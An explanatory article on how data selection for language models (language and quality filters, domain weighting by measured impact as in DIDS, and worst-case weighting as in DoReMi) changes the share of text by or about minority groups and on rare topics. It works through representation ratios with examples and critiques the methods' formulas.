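# How data selection for language models affects minority groups and less common topics

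## How training text is selected and how representation is measured

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a body of text that can contain trillions of words and comes mostly from the web. They discard most of the pages they collect and decide how much of the remaining text should come from encyclopedias, computer code, scientific papers and other sources. Researchers call this data selection, and it is usually done to produce a model that scores well on chosen tests. These decisions also determine how much of the training text comes from each group of people and how much covers each subject, whether or not anyone intended this.

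### How a model learns from text

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes pretraining as prediction repeated on an enormous scale. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training software averages the loss over a batch, a set of text sequences processed together, and computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each of the model's internal numbers would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts all of these numbers slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct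 answer at each position is the token that comes next. A model can learn in this way that roses are flowers, and it can also learn to associate professors with men if enough sentences refer to a professor as "he".

Each training update averages over a batch of text, so the make-up of the corpus affects what the model learns. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models with fully published data and code. Each batch for the smaller model held 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. If a kind of text fell from 1% of the corpus to 0.6%, it would supply about 25,000 tokens per batch on average instead of 42,000. Its influence on each update would fall roughly in proportion, although text that the model predicts badly has more influence per token.

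*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) defines perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts a text, as the exponential of the average loss. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty equals that of an even choice among 20 tokens. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or exercises on which developers compare models. When developers choose data to improve results on particular benchmarks or samples of text, those are the target tasks. Testing every choice at full size would cost too much. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which its developers price at $2.75 million. Developers therefore test many choices on proxy models, which are small models trained only to choose data for a larger one.

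### From web crawl to training batch

Most pipelines start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of around 250 billion web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) lists the steps that usually follow, in rough order. Nearly all of them use a function to score each document and a rule to decide from the score whether to keep it. The rule either applies a fixed cut-off or keeps documents with a probability that rises with their score.

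Language identification generally comes first. A classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, for example, and developers drop pages that score below a threshold. The threshold was 0.99 for C4, an early and widely used web corpus, and 0.5 for the later Dolma. A low threshold lets in some text in other languages, while a high one removes English that the classifier scores lower because it is unlike typical English in its training data. Albalak and colleagues warn that this can include dialects such as African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English used by many, though not all, African Americans. The harm from a strict threshold is even clearer for languages with little text online. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) used a first threshold of 0.69 for a Hindi model to avoid losing scarce Hindi text too early.

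Rule-based cleaning then removes pages by surface features. C4 excludes pages with fewer than five sentences, and MassiveText, another corpus, excludes documents in which a single repeated line makes up more than 30% of the text. Such rules need little computation but are imprecise. For example, a rule that removes files with lines of very even length makes sense for computer code but would also remove much poetry. Deduplication follows, deleting exact and near copies.

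These early steps remove most of the text. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules on web address, length, symbols, repetition and language left 38.7 billion, with the length rules alone removing 103 billion. Deduplication then left 9.7 billion, about one in 26 of the original documents. Their English filter removed only about 2.4% of the starting pool, whereas Dolma's removed 61.7% of web pages. The order of the steps probably explains much of this gap. Ettinger and colleagues ran the language filter near the end because it was slow, and earlier rules had presumably already removed most non-English pages. The same text would survive in either order, but the removal figure an auditor sees for a single step depends on which steps ran before it.

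A quality filter keeps documents judged good for training. Developers typically train a classifier to tell a reference collection from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that most resemble the reference. The reference for GPT-3 was Wikipedia, books and selected web pages, while the one for Olmo 3 included conversations with chatbots. A harm filter uses a word list or a classifier to drop text judged toxic, hateful or sexual. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses both kinds of filter, with one model to detect text that the developers' policies prohibit and others to score quality.

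*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) points out that quality filters and harm filters work in opposite directions, since the first define what to keep and the second define what to remove. A page unlike anything the designers had in mind therefore tends to fail a quality filter and pass a harm filter. The paper also stresses that "quality" and "toxic" refer to what a classifier flags, which may differ from a human reader's judgment.

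Quality filtering is common, but its value is still unsettled. The developers of several well-known corpora did not use a quality classifier. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that the unfiltered pool gave a lower loss than the filtered sets once the model was large enough and trained for long enough. Below that scale, the filtered sets did better.

Developers divide the remaining text into domains, which they define by source, topic, format, language or computed cluster. Each domain has a domain weight, its share of the training text. The weights sum to one, so raising one lowers others. Some developers set the weights by domain size or by judgement. Others use measured impact, an estimate of how much training on a domain improves results on the target tasks. Olmo 3's developers sorted web pages into 24 topics and trained many proxy models of 30 million parameters (adjustable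 numbers), each on a different random mixture of domains. They scored each proxy on a set of tasks, fitted equations to predict the scores from the weights, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average score, within limits on how often any text could repeat.

The last step is mechanical. *OPEN-1B* (2026), for example, drew documents from each source according to its weight, joined them end to end, cut the result into windows of 4,096 tokens and grouped the windows into batches.

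### By a group, about a group, or on a rare subject

A claim that selection "removes a minority" can refer to text by a group, such as a gardening diary in African American Language (AAL); text about a group, such as a newspaper report on a Black neighbourhood by a reporter from elsewhere; or text on a subject few people write about, such as the lichens of one island. A dialect-sensitive filter could drop the diary and keep the report, and a word list could do the reverse. Neither result would show how selection affects rarely covered subjects.

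Each category has to be counted differently, and text by a group is the hardest to count because web crawls contain hardly any information about authors. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to extract the creators' interests, occupations and locations. It left out race and gender because people state these less often on such pages and a program could easily get them wrong. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic classifier to find probable African American Language (AAL), and three native speakers checked a sample from C4. They found features of AAL in only 23% of the texts to which the classifier had given a probability of at least 0.9. Many of the doubtful documents were lists of search terms and artists' names.

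For text about a group, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) uses a simpler method. It counts the people named in web documents before and after filtering, sorted by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. The method is easy to repeat, but it misses text about a community if the text names no one on record. Measuring coverage of rare subjects requires topic labels, which are coarse. On 20,000 test pages, the topic classifier for Olmo 3 matched the reference label 76% of the time and missed 43% of the pages on history and geography. It has only 24 topics, so text about lichens would be counted under a broad topic, which could grow even if the lichen text disappeared.

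Selection can change both how much text from a given category is in the data and the character of what remains. A corpus might hold plenty of apparent AAL that consists of song lyrics, imitation and advertising. Deas and colleagues assessed character separately, asking their annotators whether a text seemed to come from a native speaker and whether it conveyed a stereotype. The annotators agreed substantially on the first question (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) but no more than chance would predict on the second (−0.02). This suggests that speakers can judge authenticity fairly consistently, but that a single count of "stereotyped" documents should be treated with caution.

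The third outcome is how well the trained model predicts such text, answers questions about it or writes it. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models on differently selected corpora and found that the characteristics of the text did not predict the effects of filtering. Quality filters improved results on most tests even though they left less text to train on. A drop in the amount of a group's text is therefore a reason to suspect that the model serves the group worse, but only a training experiment can test this.

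### Retention rate and representation ratio

Two numbers describe the first outcome. The retention rate is the fraction of a group's documents that a filter keeps. The representation ratio is the group's share of the data after selection divided by its share before; below 1 it indicates suppression, above 1 amplification. For a filter, the two are connected by a simple identity:

representation ratio = the group's retention rate ÷ the retention rate of the whole pool

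Suppose a pool of 1,000,000 documents includes 10,000 from one group, or 1%. A filter keeps half of all documents but only 30% of the group's. That leaves 3,000 of the group's documents among 500,000, a share of 0.6%. The ratio of the new share to the old is 0.6, which equals the group's retention rate divided by the overall rate (0.3 ÷ 0.5). The group's retention rate reveals the drop in share only when compared with the overall rate, because a filter that kept 30% of everything would have removed just as many of the group's documents but left its share at 1%.

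If the remaining documents pass through a second filter with the same two rates, 900 of the group's documents are left among 250,000, a share of 0.36%, and the ratio for the two filters together is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Ratios can be multiplied this way as long as each was measured on the documents that the filter actually received. A ratio from testing a filter alone may not apply, because if the second filter rejects much the same documents as the first, most of them are already gone and the further loss is smaller. Using several filters in a row is common. *OPEN-1B* started from corpora that other teams had already cleaned and scored, then applied its own cut-off to one of them, an educational collection, and kept roughly 25% of its documents. An audit of that cut-off alone would miss any losses from the earlier steps.

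Domain weights are another factor in the same multiplication, and they can raise or lower a group's share. If the developers in the invented example showed the model each of the 900 surviving documents three times, the group's share would return to just over 1%, but it would come from 900 distinct documents instead of the original 10,000.

The published figures for Olmo 3 allow the calculation for real sources. The shares below are measured in tokens, with repeated text counted each time it appears.

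| Source in Olmo 3 | Share of pool | Share of training mix | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.87 |
| Scientific PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 1.3 |
| Computer code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 4.7 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.37% | 2.56% | 7.0 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.040% | 0.042% | 1.1 |

Wikipedia and Wikibooks lost about a third of their tokens between the pool and the mix, but their share of all tokens rose slightly because the total shrank by a larger proportion.

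A representation ratio of 1 means only that selection did not change a group's or topic's share of the text. If the invented group makes up 5% of the population and 1% of the pool, an even filter leaves it at 1%. Raising that to 5% while still keeping 500,000 documents would take 25,000 documents from the group, and the pool holds only 10,000, so documents would have to be repeated or new ones collected. Real pools are also skewed. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) concludes that authors in relatively powerful social positions write a disproportionate amount of the text in the usual sources. Whether a group's share of the text should match its share of the population is debatable, and a topic such as lichens has no population share to match. The representation ratio avoids this dispute by measuring only what selection changed.

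Only measurement can show whether developers' selection methods move that ratio below or above 1 for minority groups and rare subjects, and the answer may differ between filters or weighting methods. It is harder to determine whether the remaining text still sounds like the people it represents, and whether the finished model handles their language and subjects any worse. Those answers may also differ by method.

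## Choosing domains by their measured impact on tests

Developers who set domain weights by measured impact draw more text from the domains that help most on their target tasks. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe one such method in *DIDS*. They warn in an ethics statement that selecting domains by their impact may cause "underrepresentation of minority groups or less common topics" in the trained model, and they advise users to combine the method with "ethical auditing tools".

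They don't name such a tool or test the warning. In their experiments, they never count the groups or topics in the selected data or check how well the trained model handles them. But their formulas, their data and a short list of learned weights allow a partial check.

Shi and colleagues built and tested the method, domain impact-aware data sampling, for fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They took Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it further on Tulu 3, a collection of instructions with example answers. The domain weights therefore affected only the mix of fine-tuning data.

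### Grouping samples by their gradients

Tulu 3 combines data from 18 sources, such as mathematics problems, programming exercises and logged conversations with chatbots. Shi and colleagues divide it again, because two samples from one source can change a model in different ways. They use a proxy model of 500 million parameters to compute a gradient for each sample. The full gradient is too long to work with, so they keep only the part from the last 10% of the model's layers, then the largest 10% of those numbers. They compress the result to 1,024 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves distances. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then splits the original categories into 72 clusters of samples with similar gradients, which they use as the domains.

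The clusters do not correspond neatly to subjects, let alone to groups of people. When Shi and colleagues used more than 1,000 clusters, middle-school and high-school biology fell into separate ones, as did multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions on the same material. Mathematical proofs shared a cluster with computer programs. Samples with similar instructions tended to cluster together whatever their topic.

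Text by a minority group might therefore form its own cluster, which seems most likely if it is in another language, or it might be scattered across many clusters. Lowering a cluster's weight can remove almost all of the text if it has its own cluster, but can hardly single it out if it is scattered. This makes the number of clusters important. With 18 large sources, a rare subject is weighted up or down along with the rest of its source, whereas one of 1,152 small clusters could contain little else, so the subject could lose weight on its own. Finer division also slightly improved the average test score, from 61.4 with 18 domains to 62.3 with 72 and about 62.7 with 1,152.

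### What the impact formula measures

Impact compares two imaginary training steps, one along the gradient of a domain D and one along the gradient of a target task S. If both steps would lead the model to the same predictions, the domain teaches what the task rewards. Shi and colleagues measure the gap between the two resulting sets of predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. An exact calculation is impractical. For small steps, however, the first-order part of the divergence vanishes, because probabilities always sum to one, and this leaves

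I(D, S) = ½ ΔᵀFΔ

Here Δ is the task's gradient minus the domain's gradient, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its parameters. Shi and colleagues keep only the diagonal of F, which has one number per parameter. For each parameter, they square the difference between the two gradients and multiply it by that parameter's entry in F. They then add up the results and halve the total.

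An invented model with two parameters, each with a sensitivity of 1, shows how the formula behaves. The task's gradient is (1, 0). The last column gives the score from an earlier method, dynamic gradient alignment (DGA), which multiplies the two gradients together instead.

| Domain's gradient | Relation to the task | Impact in DIDS | Score in DGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | identical | 0 | 1 |
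| (0, 1) | unrelated | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | opposed | 2 | −1 |
| (0, 3) | unrelated, but large | 5 | 0 |

A larger impact thus means less agreement with the task, yet the update rule gives more weight to domains with larger impact. The main text calls the score "normalized" but gives no formula, and the printed algorithm puts the raw ½ ΔᵀFΔ into the update. As printed, the algorithm would favour the domains that agree least with the tasks, and would hardly beat random choice on those tasks. The overview diagram also shows an impact of −0.06, although a divergence cannot be negative. The version that produced the results probably reversed the score and shifted it so that some values fell below zero.

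The step that the paper leaves out could determine whether minority text gains or loses weight. A model may badly predict text in a dialect or language that was rare in its training data, and badly predicted text tends to have large gradients, as in the last row of the table. The raw formula gives such text the highest score of the four. A simple reversal gives it the lowest, below text that works directly against the task, unless the normalisation also evens out the size of the gradients.

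### From impact to sampling probabilities

To compute the weights, the method multiplies the impact on a task by the sum of two terms for that task. The first is the drop in the task's loss since the last update. The second is the further drop expected before the next update, which the method predicts by fitting an exponential curve, L(t) = ae^(−bt) + c, to the task's past losses. If a task's loss has fallen from 2.0 to 1.8 since the last update and the curve predicts 1.7 by the next, the terms are 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.3.

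Domains therefore receive almost no credit from a task whose loss has stopped falling. This makes sense if the model has mastered the task, but loss can also stay flat because the model has trained on too little relevant text. Even if developers included a test in a small language among their targets, the model might make no progress on it. The text that could help would then receive little credit, and its weight could stay low.

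Next, the method adds up these products over all the tasks and divides the sum by the domain's previous sampling probability:

utility = Σ impact × (recent drop + expected drop) ÷ previous probability

A softmax function turns the utilities into shares. It raises e to the power of each utility and divides each result by the sum of the results, so every share is positive and the shares sum to one. Each new probability is 10% of the old one plus 90% of the new share.

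In this example, three domains start with equal weight: mathematics exercises, general-knowledge questions and questions in a minority language. The two target tasks are arithmetic, with loss terms that add up to 0.2, and English reading, with loss terms that add up to 0.1. A higher impact score means that a domain helps more with a task. Mathematics scores 3 on arithmetic and 1 on reading, which gives 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7. General knowledge scores 1 and 2, which gives 0.4. The minority-language domain scores 0.2 and 0.1, which gives 0.05.

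Dividing each domain's total by its starting probability of one third gives utilities of 2.1, 1.2 and 0.15. The softmax converts these to shares of 64.6%, 26.2% and 9.2%. Combining 90% of these shares with 10% of the old weights gives new weights of 61.4%, 27.0% and 11.6%. The table shows the minority-language domain's weight over four updates with all scores held constant. It also shows the results when that domain's total is set to zero and to −0.10.

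| Total for the minority-language domain | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33.3% | 11.6% | 16.4% | 13.5% | 15.2% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 10.5% | 11.7% | 10.9% | 11.7% |
| −0.10 | 33.3% | 8.8% | 4.7% | 1.9% | 0.3% |

Dividing by the previous probability protects the domain in the first row, because once its weight has fallen, the same small credit counts for more and the weight recovers. The domain in the second row has no credit to magnify, but the softmax still gives it a positive share. Carrying over a tenth of the old weight only slows the fall in a domain's weight.

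In the third row, dividing by the domain's weight lowers its utility from −0.3 at the first update to −5.3 at the fourth, because the negative total stays the same while the weight shrinks. Raw impact cannot be negative, so under the printed rule a total falls below zero only if a task's loss is rising or is expected to rise. Negative totals would be common if the scores were shifted to fall on both sides of zero.

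All clusters start training with equal probability, which favours small ones. The smallest source in Tulu 3 has 240 samples, or 0.03% of the pool. If it formed one of the 72 clusters, it would start at 1.4%, more than 50 times its share of the pool. After that, the probabilities depend on the scores.

### Scores and learned weights

The nine target tasks cover general reasoning, reading comprehension, two levels of mathematics, instruction following, academic knowledge, everyday physics, biomedical questions and truthfulness. Shi and colleagues use a small part of each task's validation data to set the domain weights. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 53.1 on the nine tasks before fine-tuning. It reached 58.9 after training on 100,000 random samples, 61.2 after training on the full data and 62.3 after training on 100,000 samples that DIDS selected. The nine scores printed for random selection average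 58.5, not 58.9, so it may have done slightly worse than reported. DoReMi, which weights sources by their worst-case loss, reached 59.9 after the researchers adapted it to these tasks.

The lead over the full data comes from a single test. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the selected data scored 43.0 and the full data 29.5. Across the other eight tasks, the full data was ahead by 0.4 points on average, and by about 6 points on both school mathematics and instruction following. The selected data still did well for about a tenth of the samples. But the method optimizes the sum of the scores, so a large gain on one target can hide losses on others. Weighting every cluster equally, the policy that most favors small clusters, produced the lowest average of all the sampling schemes, 57.7, so a developer who looks only at these tests has no reason to choose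 it.

The conference version of the paper adds learned weights for 10 randomly chosen clusters from a run with 256 clusters. Each began at 0.4%. Shi and colleagues report that one rose steadily to 2.8%, while four ended at 0.0%, meaning less than 0.05% before rounding. So the protective parts of the update did not stop some domains from nearly disappearing from the mix.

These four clusters supplied some text early in training, so the drop was milder over the whole run, with average weights of roughly 0.05% to 0.14%. For a cluster of average size, that is a representation ratio between about 0.1 and 0.4, compared with about 4 for the cluster that rose to 2.8%. The paper identifies the clusters only by number, so the table doesn't show whether the four held redundant drills or one community's language.

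The weights depend on the formula for impact as well as on the tasks. DGA, run for comparison, gave none of the ten clusters a weight over 1.3% and gave two of them 0.0%. Shi and colleagues put the agreement between the two methods' domain choices at about 40%.

### Does text outside the tests earn no credit?

The ethics statement gives a conclusion without an argument. The reasoning behind it is presumably this:

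1. Impact has a meaning only in relation to the target tasks.
2. A group or subject that is absent from those tasks earns no credit.
3. The weights sum to one, so weight moves from that group's text, or text on that subject, to text that does earn credit.

The first premise is true by construction, since the formula refers only to the domain, the tasks and the model. The third follows arithmetically once some domains receive more credit than others. The argument can fail at the second premise, because a gradient reflects everything a sample teaches, including its format and the kind of reasoning it requires. Text on a subject the tests omit can therefore receive credit for what it shares with them. For example, a word problem about prices in a Lagos market may help with an American arithmetic test that never mentions Nigeria. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the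 group's text is concentrated in domains of its own.

Tulu 3 is useful for testing the second premise because it includes 100,000 samples from Aya, a multilingual set of instructions, while the nine target tasks are essentially in English. Aya makes up 10.6% of the pool if the pool has 939,344 samples, as Shi and colleagues state, although the sources they list add up to 50,000 fewer. If the method gives no credit to text the tests don't cover, it should have reduced the weight of clusters made up of Aya samples, but Shi and colleagues do not report how many Aya samples it drew.

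Shi and colleagues report one result on another language, from a test of translation between English and German that was not among the targets. The model scored 17.1 before any fine-tuning, 16.8 after training on randomly selected data and 17.2 after training on data selected for nine varied targets (higher is better). When a mathematics test was the only target, the score fell to 15.9. German is among the languages with the most text on the web, and Llama's pretraining data included plenty of it, so the result is weak evidence about languages with less text.

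Another experiment comes closer to the question, though Shi and colleagues designed it to test whether DIDS copes with noise. They mixed financial text into the pool and called it "irrelevant", though it was irrelevant only to the nine tasks. As its share grew to 25%, the average score under random selection dropped from 58.9 to 54.2, presumably because financial text replaced more useful samples. Under DIDS, the average rose from 62.3 to 63.5 at a share of 20% and then slipped to 63.1.

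The rise in the score suggests that some of the financial text helped and that the method gave it credit, though the rise could also be chance variation between runs. If the method had ignored the financial text, as the argument for skew predicts, the score would have stayed near 62.3. The paper reports neither the share of financial samples in the final selection nor a test of financial knowledge, either of which would settle whether the method ignored the text.

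### The same method in pretraining

DIDS only fine-tunes a finished model, so the argument that a pretraining corpus becomes skewed has to rest on related methods. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) is the clearest example, because its rule for choosing weights is simple enough to prove things about. Like the Olmo 3 method, it fits an equation to the scores of many proxy models, but its equation is linear. Each domain's coefficient is its estimated value relative to the average domain. The basic version ranks the domains by coefficient and takes text from each in turn, up to a cap that prevents repetition, until the token budget is used up.

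A smoother version assumes that each additional amount of data from a domain is worth less than the last, so it spreads the budget more widely. But Baniecki and colleagues prove that, if the caps leave enough room, it gives positive weight to every domain with a positive coefficient and zero weight to the rest. The coefficients average zero, so some must be negative unless all domains are equally useful. A domain that helps the model can therefore get zero weight because other domains help more.

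The target was HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Of 24 web topics, the basic version filled four to their caps: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. The smoother version added social life, fashion and beauty, games, and industrial topics, and it scored better. The other 16 topics, including science and politics, got no weight. A topic at its cap has a representation ratio of about 6 (a pool of 200 billion tokens divided by a training run of 32 billion), and an excluded topic has a ratio of 0. Since science and politics are not niche interests, selection based on a narrow test can exclude any subject that doesn't help the model's score, not only less common ones.

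Rare material can also be removed before anyone measures its impact. Baniecki and colleagues divided the text more finely by crossing the 24 topics with 24 formats, such as news and academic writing. They then dropped the 288 smallest of the 576 combinations, which together held 6% of the text, because small domains made the estimates noisy. The dropped combinations therefore had a representation ratio of 0.

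Concentration on this scale is a design choice. *TiKMiX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates each domain's influence on a set of validation tasks, then chooses a mixture using a formula that rewards high total influence, even gains across tasks and a wide spread of weight over the 26 domains. The formula measures spread by the entropy of the weights, which rises so steeply near zero that giving a domain at least a little weight nearly always improves the score. The method also rejects any mixture that has a lower estimated influence on any validation task than the previous mixture had.

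This broader aim did not lower test scores. Models of 1 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 45.5, against 43.9 for the strongest competing method, and beat it on all four benchmarks outside the validation set. But the rule against losses protects only subjects that have a validation task. For other subjects, the method of Wang and colleagues relies on the reward for spread, which applies to whole domains and not to particular groups within them.

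*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) directly tests whether leaving tasks out of the targets harms the finished model. Instead of choosing domains by measured impact, its method ranks individual web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top 10% of the text. Models of 7 billion parameters trained on pages chosen for ten common benchmarks averaged 66.5 on those benchmarks, against 64.8 with a general quality filter. On 39 other benchmarks, however, they averaged 44.2, against 46.3 with the general filter.

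Choosing pages for a narrower target did more harm to scores on other tests. In shorter training runs, a model trained on pages chosen for HellaSwag alone scored 15.6 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 48.8 for one trained on pages chosen for TriviaQA.

Selecting data for some tasks does not always harm performance on others, however. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares a selection aimed at seven tasks with one aimed at three others. Changing the target raised accuracy on the new tasks and lowered it on the old ones, but on the three-task set both selections beat random choice by similar amounts. The loss on a task outside the target seems to depend on how much it has in common with the chosen tasks. None of these experiments includes a test in African American Language (AAL) or in a language with little text online. Such a test probably has less in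 common with standard English benchmarks than those benchmarks have with each other, so these results may understate the loss for such text.

A broader set of targets reduces the problem. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found no improvement on tests outside the set when the number of target benchmarks grew from one to five, but scores on those tests then climbed steadily as the number rose to 39. Larger models also did best when more of the text was kept, with the best share rising from about 3% at a small training budget to 30% at one a thousand times larger. Shi and colleagues advise users of DIDS to choose varied target tasks, but many dialects and rare subjects have no tests, so developers cannot include them as targets.

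## Weighting sources by the worst-case loss

A selection method that uses no target tasks would avoid the problem that some groups and subjects have no tests. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) proposed an influential early method of this kind. It gives more weight to domains where a small model's predictions lag furthest behind those of a similar model trained earlier, whereas DIDS favours domains that help on chosen tests. Xie and colleagues expected this to be good for fairness. They argue that training for the average can neglect "minority subgroups that do not contribute heavily to the loss", while a worst-case objective promotes good performance on all groups. In their experiments, however, the groups are sources of text, such as Wikipedia or GitHub.

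### A reference model, a proxy model and a large model

DoReMi trains three models. The first, a reference model of 280 million parameters, learns from the sources in their default proportions. The second, a proxy model of the same size, produces new weights for the sources. The third, the 8-billion-parameter model the developers want, trains in the ordinary way on text sampled according to those weights. Training the two small models adds about 8% to the computation needed for the large one.

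The proxy trains with group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which aims at the worst-served group instead of the average. Its objective is

min over θ, max over α: Σ αᵢ × [Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(ref)]

Here θ stands for the proxy's parameters and αᵢ for the weight of source i. Lᵢ(θ) is the proxy's average loss per token on that source, and Lᵢ(ref) is the reference model's. The difference between the two is the excess loss. For a given proxy, maximizing over the weights puts all the weight on the source with the highest excess loss. Minimizing over θ then finds the proxy for which this highest excess loss is smallest.

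The algorithm works towards this in small steps. At each step it draws the same number of examples from every source on average, measures the excess loss token by token (counting negative values as zero), and updates the weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(excess loss)

It rescales the weights to sum to one and uses them to scale each source's influence on the proxy's next update. Suppose three sources start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. After one update, their weights are 41.5%, 30.7% and 27.8%. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, the first source would have nearly 94% of the weight. In practice, its excess loss should fall as the proxy concentrates on it, and another source can then gain weight. The final domain weights are each source's average weight over the whole run.

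A weight that reached zero would stay there, because each update multiplies the current weight. Xie and colleagues therefore combine the weights at every step with an equal split across sources, using 99.9% of the former and 0.1% of the latter. With 22 sources, this gives each one at least 0.0045% of the mix. The smallest source in their main experiment normally supplies 0.27%, so the minimum is only about a sixtieth of its usual share.

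Subtracting the reference loss is essential because some text, such as a list of random serial numbers, is hard for any model to predict. A method that used raw loss would keep giving such text weight to no benefit. Xie and colleagues tested this with models of 280 million parameters. With weights based on raw loss, the final model had a loss of 2.66 on its worst source, compared with 2.39 under the default weights and 2.19 with excess loss. Favouring the sources where the reference model had the lowest loss gave a far worse result, 4.27.

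Subtracting the reference model's loss has a drawback for scarce text, because a reference model that has seen little of a language will also predict it badly. Suppose a well-trained small model could reach a loss of 2.5 on a dialect, but the reference model, having seen hardly any of it, reaches 4.0 and the proxy reaches 4.1. The excess loss is 0.1, so the dialect looks almost fully learned even though the proxy could improve by 1.6. DoReMi judges how badly a group is served by how far the proxy is behind the reference model, which may also serve that group badly.

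### Which sources grew and which shrank

The main experiment used The Pile, a public collection of 22 sources. Its creators had set the default weights by judgement. The table shows some of the changes to these weights and the 8-billion-parameter model's loss on each source (lower is better).

| Source in The Pile | Default share | DoReMi share | Representation ratio | Loss, default | Loss, DoReMi |
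|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 5.4 | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.42% | 5.0% | 12 | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| PhilPapers (philosophy) | 0.27% | 2.7% | 10 | 1.67 | 1.39 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 0.76 | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| PubMed abstracts | 8.5% | 1.1% | 0.13 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 10.7% | 0.46% | 0.043 | 1.60 | 1.46 |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 10.5% | 0.36% | 0.034 | 1.64 | 1.38 |

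Eight of the 22 sources had a default share below 1%. All eight grew, and their combined share of the mix rose from 3.9% to 12.6%. Of the 14 larger sources, only general web text grew. Weighting sources by a model's difficulties can thus increase the share of a specialised subject such as philosophy tenfold without anyone deciding to prioritise it.

Part of this growth probably comes from the equal starting weights, which favour small sources, as they do in DIDS. Each source started at 4.5%, and the final figure includes the early steps. Among the eight small sources, only YouTube subtitles ended above 4.5%. The other seven shrank during the run but still finished above their default shares.

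### Better predictions from less text

The 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity improved on all 22 sources, including the 13 whose weights had fallen. ArXiv's share fell by 97%, yet the loss on arXiv papers improved slightly more than the loss on general web text, whose share had grown more than fivefold. Average accuracy on five tests of question answering and text completion rose from 20.0% to 26.6%. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose by ten points, even though the weight of Wikipedia, which Xie and colleagues say the test draws on, had fallen.

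Xie and colleagues explain this by entropy, which measures how unpredictable a text is, and by transfer between sources. Very predictable text takes few examples to learn. Very unpredictable text also needs few, they suggest, because an untrained model already spreads its guesses evenly over all tokens, which is close to the best possible prediction. Developers can then move weight from both extremes to text of medium difficulty, and what the model learns from that text also helps it predict the other sources.

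They offer this as a hypothesis and support it with a toy language of three words. One source always uses the same word, one uses the three words unevenly, and one picks among them at random. A learner starts from the guess that all three words are equally likely and estimates each source separately. By the paper's formula, ten samples from each source give errors of 0.0055, 0.040 and 0.055. If the random source's ten samples go to the other two instead, five each, all three errors fall, to 0.0026, 0.028 and 0. The random source's error falls even though it has no samples left, because the starting guess was already right for it and samples only added noise.

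The example proves that cutting a source can be harmless, but it involves no transfer between sources, and hardly any human writing resembles random words. A dialect or a small language has strong regularities, and if developers cut text written in it, the result depends on how much a model can learn about those regularities from the remaining text. For arXiv, the model could probably learn a lot from the rest of the web, which contains plenty of scientific English. The large model also trained on about 105 billion tokens, so even arXiv's 0.36% share came to nearly 400 million, more than many small languages could supply at any weight.

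Reducing a source's share therefore need not make the model worse, but the finding has limits even for The Pile. When Xie and colleagues used proxy and final models of equal size, perplexity improved on all 22 sources at 280 million parameters, on 15 at 510 million, on 17 at 760 million and on 19 at 1 billion. The per-source losses should also be read with some caution, because under the default weights they run only from 1.58 to 1.71, a surprisingly narrow range for material as different as computer code, e-mail and novels. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, most of them common words, so it can improve while a model loses rare facts. Some of these facts may need a minimum share of the text before a model learns them at all.

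### Minorities inside a source

The fairness argument for DoReMi, like the argument that DIDS skews the data, assumes that each group has its own domain. In The Pile, writers of African American Language (AAL) are presumably scattered through web pages, subtitles and forum posts, and the algorithm uses only the average loss of each source. Suppose a dialect makes up 0.1% of general web text and has an excess loss of 1.0, while the rest of the text has an excess loss of 0.1. The dialect then raises the source's average from 0.1 to 0.1009, which changes the source's weight by less than 0.1% per update, even if the dialect is the worst-served variety in the collection.

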